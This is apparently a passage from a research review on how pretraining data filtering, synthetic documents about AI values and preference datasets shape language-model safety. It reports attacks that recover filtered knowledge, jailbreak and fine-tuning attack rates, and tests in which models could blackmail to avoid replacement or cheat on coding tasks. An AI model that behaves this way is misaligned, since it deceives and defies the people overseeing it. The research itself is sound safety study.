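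*Deep Ignorance* compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch with and without filtering out documents related to biological threats. It tested them on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so the study dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34% to 35%, while guessing would score 25%. In a harder format, where the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than guessing. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

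The researchers then tried to teach the missing subject with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant papers. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with post-training safeguards. One such safeguard was *circuit breaking*, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful material. Training on only ordinary Wikipedia text soon disabled circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on the proxy knowledge.

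O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many, and that someone who can run a hundred can easily run more. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data. WMDP's papers and questions cost over $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material could be harder to obtain.

Filtering failed when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. An assistant with web search could have the same weakness, because it can find documents that were not in its training data. Circuit breaking, which disrupts the processing of harmful text wherever it comes from, helped when the abstract was in the prompt, and combining it with filtering worked better than either alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who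 both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

These were base models without assistant training, and the test measured factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out laboratory work. The result is still much stronger evidence for filtering than any of the toxicity experiments.

### Removing words instead of documents

A filter that deletes whole documents also deletes a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes a filter that flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. The filter removed more than 8% of the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. With this method, a gardening page with one sentence on treating a poisonous sting would lose only that sentence.

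The researchers filtered out medical content as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while trying to keep biology. They labelled a sample of tokens using the internal activity of an existing language model, then trained a small classifier on this sample to label the whole corpus. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token because a word like "virus" might refer to a disease or to computer security. The researchers used the labels in two ways. In *loss masking*, the model reads the medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In *removal*, a placeholder also replaces each of these tokens, so the model never sees them.

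The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering was more effective in the larger ones. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. In free conversation they still used medical words, but incorrectly, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but had no visible effect on subjects less related to medicine.

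Rathi and Radford also tested how much medical text it took to restore the removed knowledge. They compared filtering with RMU, an *unlearning* method meant to erase a subject from a finished model. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up with the unfiltered model as the model that had undergone RMU. Loss masking required about three times as much text as RMU, but document filtering required only 1.5 times as much. Document filtering looks less effective here than in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, although the subjects, models and unlearning methods were different.

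The researchers trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more of the ordinary ones. This was their most surprising result, because one might expect a model to need some knowledge of a subject to learn to refuse questions about it. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

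Rathi and Radford suggest that the model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is an easy task. The filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, which supports this explanation because both subjects were unfamiliar to them. A developer could therefore use token filtering to make a model refuse everything about a subject, but probably not to make it refuse only some questions about it.

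Some newer methods try to avoid the need for accurate labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) discusses training methods that confine harmful knowledge to specific parameters, which the developer can then delete. One of them still worked when the labels identified only half of the harmful examples. *DETER* (2026) compares its method mainly with filtering, and tests whether the text that filtering excludes has a better use. The method periodically updates the model during pretraining to suppress the unwanted subject, and aims to make that subject harder to learn later.

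### Knowledge and disposition

Filtering worked well for biology and medicine but badly for harmful text in general. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because hazardous knowledge is precise and comes from a small number of documents, whereas toxicity and willingness to help with a crime are dispositions that require no rare facts. A model that has never read how to grow a particular virus can't work out the procedure from unrelated text, but it can put together an insult from common words without having read one.

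Maini and colleagues and Li, Chen and colleagues also claim that a model needs examples of harm to recognise and avoid it. If so, heavy filtering should make models less safe, whereas if dispositions are simply hard to filter out, filtering should make little difference to them.

O'Brien and colleagues tested their explanation on two assistants from the *Safety Pretraining* project, one with filtered pretraining data and one without. When they fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests with answers, the filtered assistant was only slightly more resistant, which fits the idea that filtering does little to change a disposition. The filtered assistant was much more vulnerable when they filled the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. This fits the idea that models need examples of harm. O'Brien and colleagues' biology models resisted fine-tuning far better, so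 the contrast between knowledge and disposition held up under broadly similar attacks, although the assistants had only a quarter as many parameters as the biology models.

The refusal experiment by Rathi and Radford is also consistent with this. Unfamiliar medical terms make medical questions easy for a model to recognise. Toxic text consists mostly of ordinary words, so a model trained without abusive text can't recognise it in the same way.

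Filtering does affect a model's dispositions, however. The strictest filter that Longpre and colleagues tried cut toxic generation by about half, and they found that fine-tuning reduces the effects of pretraining data without eliminating them. The untreated 4chan model was also much more toxic than the clean one. But filtering doesn't seem to produce a disposition that survives an attack or further training.

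The claim that models need examples of harm has weaker support. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* found that ordinary base models could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so normal web text apparently contains enough examples. A shortage would mainly affect models with unusually clean data. Better recognition also doesn't guarantee safer behaviour. Sam and colleagues found that models given safety data from the start had the clearest internal separation between harmful and harmless text, but models given it later were safer under ordinary sampling.

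Training examples about harmful subjects may not need to be harmful themselves. When Maini and colleagues supplemented the safe-only data with rewritten pages that discussed harmful subjects without promoting them, the attack success rate fell from 43.8% to 33.6%, below the rate for raw web text. Tice and colleagues similarly found that filtering text about AI added little once they had included positive examples. Adding suitable text may therefore shape a model's disposition more than filtering does.

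Deciding what to delete is also harder for harmful text in general than for a technical subject. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of pretraining filters, includes an advert for cannabis sweets that the filters let through, although two safety classifiers rated it unsafe. Its annotators wanted to keep 76 sentences because they contained practical instructions. One annotator worried that removing such a sentence would deprive people with a medical condition of health information. Filtering for "harm" requires thousands of judgements like these, and people will disagree about many of them.

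Some behaviours also depend on both what a model knows and what it is willing to do. Filtering out biology papers reduces the danger when someone asks for help growing a dangerous virus, because a model without the relevant knowledge might agree and then produce nonsense. But the same model might be just as willing to write a convincing phishing email, and the filtering does not reduce that danger.

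The distinction between knowledge and disposition is plausible and explains most of the results so far, but no experiment has tested it in isolation. The studies of toxicity and harmful compliance used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* and different tests. A better experiment would remove equal amounts of text from the same corpus, hazardous biology in one run and abusive text in another. Both models would then go through the same assistant training and attacks.

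### A comparison from image generation

The closest thing to a full dose-response experiment used an image generator rather than a language model. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on collections of about 8 million pictures with different shares of unsafe ones, then gave each version 9,000 prompts designed to produce unsafe images and 1,000 harmless prompts.

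| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

With harmless prompts, about 1% of the generated images were unsafe whatever the training data. The effect of unsafe training images depended on their proportion rather than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output in a collection of 8 million, but 26.2% in a collection of 1 million. When 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, collections of both sizes gave similar results.

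Even when Friedrich and colleagues removed every training picture that any of four classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the output was unsafe. They think the model can combine individually harmless parts into an unsafe image. After fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures, the fully filtered model's unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, though the model remained safer than those that had started with unsafe data.

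Unlike the safe-only language models, the filtered image models were never less safe than the unfiltered ones, possibly because they had no refusal training for the filtering to interfere with. Nudity and sexual content in the models' output increased steadily with the share of unsafe training images, but hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model has to learn what a naked body looks like from examples, whereas whether a scene is hateful often depends on its context.

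## How pretraining text about AI and values shapes the finished assistant

Any web corpus includes material about AI, such as novels and films about rogue computers, news reports, and research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. If a model learns from this material how AI systems behave, then telling it to act as an AI assistant may bring out that behaviour. Tice and colleagues call this *self-fulfilling misalignment*. The evidence for it is good on multiple-choice tests but weak elsewhere. Text that shows an AI acting on good values can improve the finished assistant, but how much of the improvement lasts depends heavily on post-training.

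The hypothesis starts from the premise that a base model predicts text better if it can work out who is speaking. In a novel, for example, a smuggler and a customs officer answer the same question differently. During pretraining the model therefore learns many characters, or *personas*, and what each tends to do. The words "You are an AI assistant" select one of them. Tice and colleagues define the *alignment prior* as the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when it acts as a given persona. If the hypothesis is right, SFT and preference training adjust that mix rather than create an assistant from nothing.

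### Adding AI characters to the corpus

Tice and colleagues trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One was trained on unfiltered text. For another, a keyword filter removed documents that mentioned a fictional AI such as HAL 9000, an AI company or a term such as "large language model". It also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills". The filter was deliberately broad and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, including a lot of neutral writing about technology.

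The last two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of their tokens. These documents look like news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts or film summaries, and in them an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the misaligned option in one model's documents, while in the other's it takes the aligned option and the text explains why.

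Other language models wrote the documents based on the test questions. Each of 2,671 questions had about 2,800 documents of each kind. Another 1,503 questions, drawn from a textbook on AI safety, had no documents, so they test whether the effect extends to scenarios the documents don't cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices when the prompt describes the model as an AI.

| Pretraining text | Base model, matched questions | Base model, held-out questions | After SFT and DPO, matched | After SFT and DPO, held-out |
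|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misaligned AI documents added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned AI documents added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect on the base models, and the effect extended to the held-out questions. The evidence that ordinary web text does harm is less clear. The unfiltered model scored 45%, where guessing would score 50%, so it showed barely any preference. It was also the most inclined to pick an answer by its position. Tice and colleagues present every question in both orders, so picking by position pulls the score towards 50%, which may account for some of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models.

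Misaligned documents had a much clearer effect when they came at the end of training. In another run, Tice and colleagues trained the finished unfiltered base model on a further billion tokens, half of them from misaligned documents. The model then chose the misaligned action 74% of the time on matched questions and 68% on held-out ones. Descriptions of AI can therefore make a base model's answers to these questions more or less aligned.

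### What remained after SFT and DPO

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, with data and methods taken from Olmo 3. The gap between the unfiltered model and the model trained with aligned documents shrank from 36 percentage points to 29. With a prompt that described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% for the unfiltered model and 9% for the model trained with aligned documents. Post-training barely changed the filtered model and made the model trained with aligned documents slightly worse, probably because the safety examples in the post-training data mostly concern misuse.

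Surprisingly, the model that had read misaligned documents throughout pretraining ended at 27%, well below the unfiltered model's 41% and also below the filtered model's score. The models ranked in the same order with all four system prompts that Tice and colleagues tried. They suggest, as Li, Chen and colleagues did for their 4chan result, that early exposure to bad examples makes bad behaviour easier to suppress later.

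But models trained on misaligned documents only in midtraining or afterwards ended at 47% to 48%, worse than the unfiltered model. Their training included about a tenth as many of these documents and put them last, so either the amount or the timing could explain the difference. In the original run, the model's misalignment fell sharply early in midtraining, although the rate of misaligned documents in its training data had not changed. Tice and colleagues have no explanation for this. Because each run took about 20,000 GPU hours, they trained each model only once, so the surprising result may be partly due to random variation in training.

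Introducing the aligned documents early made little difference. A model trained on 500 million tokens of them at the very end of base training had a final rate of 14%, compared with 12% for a model trained on eleven times as many throughout. This suggests that the effect came mostly from the documents' content. A developer could also apply the method to an existing base model, which makes it cheaper.

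When Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 730 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code, the misalignment rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them. The models trained with aligned documents scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

Ordinary development can also produce about the same low score without aligned documents. The Allen Institute's own 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 assistants scored 13% and 14% on the matched questions. Those models had far more pretraining data, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

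### Whether the effect extends beyond multiple choice

The held-out questions only partly address the concern that the synthetic documents resemble the test, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions and both offer the same kind of choice on the same subjects. Tice and colleagues also tried adding long stories about good AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These worked much less well than documents based on the test scenarios. This may be because much of the stories' text is plot and scenery, but the result also fits the simpler explanation that documents help most when they closely resemble the test.

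In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. After pretraining, one version was trained on 230,000 aligned documents, another on 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason about mathematics, code and other questions through SFT and reinforcement learning. OpenAI left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

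On the multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though all were much more aligned than the 6.9-billion-parameter models and the differences between them were smaller. OpenAI then tested them in conversation, for example on whether they followed its rules for model behaviour or deceived users. Both versions trained on extra documents did at least as well as the one without, and the kind of document made little difference on most tests. The version trained on misaligned documents did better on one test of concern for people's long-term well-being, as did the version trained on aligned documents in a scenario where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced.

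In the last group of tests, the models had tools and longer tasks, including programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. The three versions' average results on these tests didn't differ significantly.

These results don't fit well with the idea that models simply imitate the AI characters they have read about, since the misaligned documents should then have done harm. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make alignment a more prominent subject for the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. The same mechanism might explain why misaligned text helped in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. Alternatively, the documents may have taught the models to recognise a safety test. OpenAI tried only one collection of documents, about 340 million tokens, and added it late, so a different collection or an earlier start might work better.

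### Teaching values from the start of pretraining

The documents that Tice and colleagues used describe AI systems from the outside. Minder and colleagues instead had the future assistant comment on ordinary web pages in its own voice. They call the method *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. It works as follows:

1. A classifier picks out harmful documents, and the researchers add a random sample of harmless ones with the same number of tokens. Together these make up about 10% of the corpus.
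2. A language model reads each selected document up to a random point. It also reads a *constitution*, a written list of values for the assistant.
3. It writes a short comment, 53 tokens on average, on what it has just read. The comment is in the first person and cites relevant articles of the constitution.
4. The comment goes into the document at that point, after a special marker that means the assistant is speaking.
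5. The model trains on the document and the comment together, with the usual next-token objective.

The comments, which Minder and colleagues call *reflections*, added only 0.55% to the training text. The main experiment used models with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, in five versions:

| Version | Harmful documents | Reflections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Included | None |
| Filtered | Model does not learn to predict them | None |
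| Early | Included | Throughout pretraining |
| Late | Included | Only in midtraining |
| Early and late | Included | Throughout pretraining, then again in midtraining |

Comparing the early and late versions helps separate the effect of order from the effect of content. In the late version, the model first sees the selected documents without reflections, then sees them again with reflections during midtraining. The second time, it reads the documents as context but learns only from the reflections, so both versions learn from the same tokens in a different order.

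All five versions had the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, and none had preference training or reinforcement learning. A language model had rewritten the answers in those conversations so that the assistant expressed the same values, with similar reflections.

The timing of the reflections made a large difference to the models' values. On moral dilemmas faced by an AI, the early version chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the late one. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that a trial of a life-saving drug has fabricated results, and must decide whether to report this or hide it so that patients keep the drug. The early version also scored 14 points higher on difficult questions about the constitution. Neither filtering nor adding reflections only in midtraining improved results on the dilemmas. The two versions with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest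 among 16 values, while the others favoured learning and creativity.

The results were different for *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. All three versions with reflections resisted them better than the ordinary and filtered versions, and adding reflections only in midtraining worked at least as well as adding them early. A developer who cares only about refusals may therefore not need to change the rest of pretraining.

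The comparison of early and late reflections isn't perfect, because the late version learns its reflections without learning from the surrounding text at the same time. Its poor results may be partly due to that. In a smaller experiment, Minder and colleagues kept early reflections but stopped the model from learning to predict the harmful documents around them, and this removed most of the benefit on questions about the constitution.

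Both measures of values are multiple-choice tests, scored by the probability the model assigns to each option. When the models could write freely, they often hedged or refused. The advantage on the dilemmas was only about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Minder and colleagues interpret the rise to 19 points in the larger model as a sign that the benefit grows with scale, but two sizes with one run each are weak evidence for a trend.

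### How post-training brings out the values

Most of the early version's advantage on the dilemmas disappeared when Minder and colleagues used the original SFT answers instead of answers to the same prompts that matched the reflections. They argue that SFT has to attach the assistant to the character the model learned in pretraining, which they call *persona binding*. Otherwise, the model may act as a different character.

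To check whether anything carries over from pretraining, the researchers removed every SFT conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early version still cited the missing article, on average 21% as often as it did after full SFT. The ordinary version never did, because it had not seen the article. SFT alone therefore can't have produced the early version's citations, though citing a rule is easier than following it.

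Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety conversations in the SFT data from 0% to 60%. Resistance to jailbreaks improved sharply as the share rose to about 5% and only slightly after that, while the scores for values barely changed.

Later training also affected values and refusals differently. After 60,000 examples from a chemistry education dataset, all the versions did worse on the dilemmas and the constitution, but those with early reflections kept their lead. Refusals fell sharply, with the attack success rate on one set of plain harmful requests rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every version.

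### When to start adding safety data

Sam and colleagues also studied timing, but with the rewritten pages and refusal dialogues from *Safety Pretraining*. Their base models were safest when training on this material began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and the pattern was similar after SFT.

The differences were clearest after further fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics. With ordinary sampling, the models that began receiving the safety material after 20% of pretraining now had the lowest attack success rate, and starting early generally worked better than starting late. With the tag-based search procedure, the rate was still lowest for models that received the material from the start, probably because they had the most time to learn the link between the tag and harmful text.

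Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning general language and facts before it learns about safety, because safety lessons that come too early might produce only shallow rules. They didn't test this explanation directly. In their study, an earlier start also meant more safety material in total, whereas Minder and colleagues kept the amount fixed. The two studies don't really conflict over early training, since even starting 60% of the way through pretraining leaves 40% of it for the safety material, much more than a short midtraining stage would.

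The safety material did not obviously reduce general ability. Models trained on it from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for those trained only on safe text. They were also slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. The facts preserved in the rewritten pages may explain some of the difference in trivia scores.

### Regular safety checks in the text

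Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that a model can learn unsafe behaviour even if every document it reads is safe. They demonstrate this in an invented medical world where drugs cause good or bad health outcomes. A document may warn that drug B leads to heart failure, because patients need to know about side effects. The model must not tell someone which drug to use to cause heart failure, but that answer is the same fact stated in reverse.

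They trained small models, with 135 million parameters, on several versions of this world. Models trained without any of the reversed statements could still infer the forbidden answers. An attack that supplied the first words of the answer succeeded 31% of the time, and harmless fine-tuning raised the success rate to 43%. Deleting the warnings as well nearly eliminated the problem, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from about 73% to 54%. *Deep Ignorance* didn't encounter this limit on filtering, because a complex laboratory procedure is much harder to infer than a reversed sentence.

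Their alternative makes safety checks part of the text. They divide each document into passages of up to about 100 words, and after each passage a small classifier adds "Safe", or "Unsafe" and the type of harm. The text ends after an unsafe verdict. SFT uses the same format, so the finished assistant checks its own answer as it writes and stops after an unsafe verdict. In the invented world, this reduced the two attack success rates to 8% and 2% without lowering accuracy.

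Li, Tang and colleagues then applied the method to a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of web text. They compared it with a model that had learned to make the checks only in SFT. The model with checks in pretraining recognised 91% of unsafe answers, while the SFT-only model recognised 80%, but it raised slightly more false alarms. It also resisted attacks better, particularly when an attacker fine-tuned it on harmful examples. However, it had seen far more checks, so the experiment doesn't show whether checks in pretraining work better than the same number in SFT.

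The protection against fine-tuning depends on the developer keeping control of the model. In the main test, the developer added about 30 of the original SFT examples to the attacker's data and started each answer with the opening marker of a safety check. With both measures, the attack success rate was zero after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. Without them, the rates rose to 21% and 80%. Someone who downloads the model can leave both out, so the method gives little protection to models with public parameters.

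### When fine-tuning conflicts with the documents

Much recent work adds documents about values only in midtraining, which takes far less compute than repeating pretraining. The effects last in some experiments and disappear quickly in others. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked good AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on 26 questions about animal welfare, against 40% for a model trained on example conversations. The advantage was gone after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated examples. The conversations also contained far less text than the documents, about 0.2 million tokens against 5 million, so the original gap may be due more to the amount of text than to its format.

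The documents Tice and colleagues added still had an effect after a much longer round of SFT and DPO, but even their smallest set of documents was about 100 times as large. The amount of text about values may matter a lot, although the models, subjects and training methods also differed.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested a harder case, where the fine-tuning data conflicts with the earlier training. They invented a world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages and can either choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that shares out the work fairly. Because the world is fictional, the models can't have learned its rules in pretraining. The largest model had 110 billion parameters and was trained on 190 million tokens of text about AI dispatchers that follow the charter.

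After midtraining, one model learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required. When the charter later required a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A model midtrained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the same fine-tuning. The midtraining documents determined how each model generalized from the same examples.

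Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. After this change, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, its answers still described the rules correctly and put them ahead of profit about as often as before. A developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change, which is another reason for caution about multiple-choice tests.

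The documents had more effect when the fine-tuning supported them. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's rules, while two others appeared only in midtraining. Midtraining on documents about the charter raised the largest model's compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53%. Anthropic reports a more favourable result from a method that first trains a model on documents about its intended values and then fine-tunes it on examples of aligned behaviour. At every number of examples tested, from 1,250 to 80,000, AI agents trained on both showed less misaligned behaviour than those trained on the examples alone.

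The effect of pretraining text also depends on the type of post-training. Baines and colleagues repeated the trading experiment on a 26-billion-parameter model, again with examples in which the charter and profit agreed. After SFT, reading about the charter made the model 34 percentage points more likely to follow it. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When they let the model reason first, it often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it, and then picked the cheapest one anyway.

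## What harmful content real preference datasets contain

Researchers estimate that between about 6% and 44% of the chosen answers in Anthropic's HH dataset are harmful. They looked at different parts of the dataset, and some were stricter about what counts as harmful. A harmful rejected answer can be useful, so the safety of the chosen answer matters more, and it varies a lot between datasets. The people who labelled HH and PKU-SafeRLHF usually preferred the less harmful answer, even when it was still harmful. Visitors to LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against refusals.

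### Where the pairs come from

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic's crowd workers created the HH data by chatting with a language model. For the helpful part, about 73% of the data, they asked for advice and picked the more helpful of two replies. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model and picked the *more harmful* of two replies, which became the rejected answer. Anthropic deliberately left harm undefined, and the workers' prompts ranged from questions about violent crimes to one asking what the model would write with alphabet soup.

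The Peking University group that made PKU-SafeRLHF also made BeaverTails, and the two datasets overlap substantially. For BeaverTails, annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labeled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each prompt separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. A developer can therefore see when an answer won on harmlessness but was still unsafe, which isn't possible with HH because it records only which answer won.

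Visitors to LMArena type any prompt they like, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. For the Tülu 3 preference data, language models write the answers and a judge model ranks them. The process for Olmo 3 is similar.

### Three faults

A safety pair can go wrong in three ways, and each needs a different repair. These invented pairs show the difference:

- Both answers are harmful. A diner asks how to leave a restaurant without paying. One answer suggests the toilet window, and the other suggests complaining about a hair that the diner has brought along. Whichever answer wins, the model learns to help, so the developer has to drop the pair or write a better answer.
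- The harmful answer carries the better mark. An employee wants a fake doctor's note to get Friday off. The chosen answer supplies the note, and the rejected one suggests asking for a day's leave. Swapping the labels repairs this pair.
- Reasonable people disagree about the label. A woman wants a rude limerick for her brother's birthday. One answer is savage about his cooking and the other only teases him. Some people would find the savage one unkind, and others would say that the gentle one ignores the request. The developer has to decide what the assistant should do, because more careful labelling won't settle it.

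### How much of HH is harmful

The low estimate comes from *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 Turbo to read both versions of all 160,800 conversations in HH's training set and answer a list of questions about the last reply. GPT-4 Turbo rated 94.2% of the chosen replies and 89.5% of the rejected ones as harmless. Specific harms were rare, but roughly twice as common among the rejected replies. For example, 1.3% of chosen replies and 2.4% of rejected ones discriminated against a group, while 0.6% of chosen replies and 1.2% of rejected ones put someone's privacy at risk. On a 1% sample, two smaller models mostly agreed with GPT-4 Turbo about harmlessness, but not about vaguer qualities such as eloquence.

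Chehbouni and colleagues looked only at the harmless part and labelled 4,200 of its chosen answers by hand:

| Label | Share | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 43.7% | Answers the harmful request or insults a minority |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Misunderstands, repeats the question or writes nonsense |
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Declines for safety reasons or explains the problem |

Many of the harmful replies were chosen only because the alternative was worse. In one conversation, a detective with no leads wants to frame a homeless man for murder. The rejected reply suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing too, while the chosen reply asks whether the detective has any other homeless friends to pick from.

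The two audits conflict less than they seem to. GPT-4 Turbo rated 5.8% of all chosen replies as harmful, or about 9,300. Even if all of them came from the harmless part of HH, which has about 42,500 pairs, they would make up only 22% of it. So the large share of ordinary advice in HH can explain at most about 16 of the 38 percentage points between 5.8% and 43.7%. The rest is probably because the human judges were stricter, and perhaps also because GPT-4 Turbo judged only the last reply.

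The hand labels are uncertain too. When Chehbouni and colleagues relabelled 400 conversations, the two sets of labels had an agreement score of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The share of each category barely changed, so the 43.7% is more reliable than the label on any one conversation. But the researchers did the labelling themselves, and other people might label the conversations differently.

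### Refusals that depend on who is mentioned

The unhelpful answers cause a different problem, because a model trained on them may learn to dodge questions. Chehbouni and colleagues tested this with three old base models that had little or no safety training. For each of three versions of the data, they trained the models on the chosen answers and then used DPO. One version left out every pair whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". The table shows how often the models refused 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones from XSTest, a test for needless refusals.

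| Training data | GPT-2, unsafe | GPT-2, safe | Pythia, unsafe | Pythia, safe | OPT, unsafe | OPT, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful part only | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| All of HH | 61% | 34% | 44% | 16% | 63% | 26% |
| HH without identity terms | 49% | 23% | 39% | 17% | 59% | 21% |

The harmless part clearly taught the models to refuse, but they also refused many safe prompts. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model responds that it doesn't understand. For example, after training on all of HH, Pythia responded to a question about ending a contract by apologizing and asking the user to rephrase. Some of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from models habitually responding that they don't understand.

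The rate of needless refusals also varied by identity group. The researchers put each identity term into 25 safe question templates, and GPT-2 trained on all of HH refused 92% of the questions about African Americans and 88% of those about Hispanic people. The rates were 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". In HH, words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmless part, where workers were trying to provoke the model, while "young" and "old" appear more often in requests for advice. Dropping the pairs with identity terms removed only about 4% of the data but lowered refusals for nearly every group. This suggests that the models had learned to treat some groups' names as a sign of a harmful request. A larger modern model might be less prone to this mistake.

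### What remains after strict filtering

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) needed pairs with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one for *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They started with 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from HH, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer was safe. Of these 92,840 pairs, 10,931 met the condition, and the researchers released them as the PiKacHHU dataset.

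They report how many chosen answers were unsafe, how many rejected answers were safe and how many pairs they kept. Those three figures are enough to work out all four combinations:

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe (kept) | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Only about 0.3% of the pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF have inverted safety labels, according to the ratings of the judge used by Kumar and colleagues, although they describe the dataset's labels as effectively inverted. By far the most common problem is that both answers are harmful. Swapping the labels would make those pairs worse, because the annotators usually picked the safer answer.

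In HH, by contrast, most of the discarded pairs had two safe answers. The sample is larger than the whole harmless part of HH, so it must include pairs from the helpful part, where the rejected answer is normally just less useful. Those pairs aren't mislabelled, though they are no use for teaching refusal.

A judge that only looks for unsafe text can also miss a bad label. In an example Kumar and colleagues give from HH, someone asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address. The rejected answer declines, and the chosen one is "Sure, what's your question?" Neither answer contains anything dangerous, but the label favours the one that sounds willing to help.

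To check GPT-4o-mini's judgments, two of the researchers labelled 200 answers that models had given to safety tests. Its labels matched theirs on 93%, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had labelled an unsafe answer safe. If it made the same kind of error on the datasets, they would contain somewhat more unsafe answers than it counted.

Small, clean datasets may improve safety more than large, noisy ones. Kumar and colleagues started with a version of LLaMA-3-8B without its safety training, which gave harmful answers to 92% of the prompts in three safety tests. DPO on about 7,400 PiKacHHU pairs reduced this to 22%, while DPO on 36,000 BeaverTails pairs reduced it only to 72%. Both sets paired a safe answer with an unsafe one, but the BeaverTails set had far fewer distinct prompts relative to its size, and the researchers suspect that many of its labels were still wrong. They didn't train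 on the unfiltered versions of HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, so the experiment can't show how much the filtering itself helped.

### Finding out what people voted for

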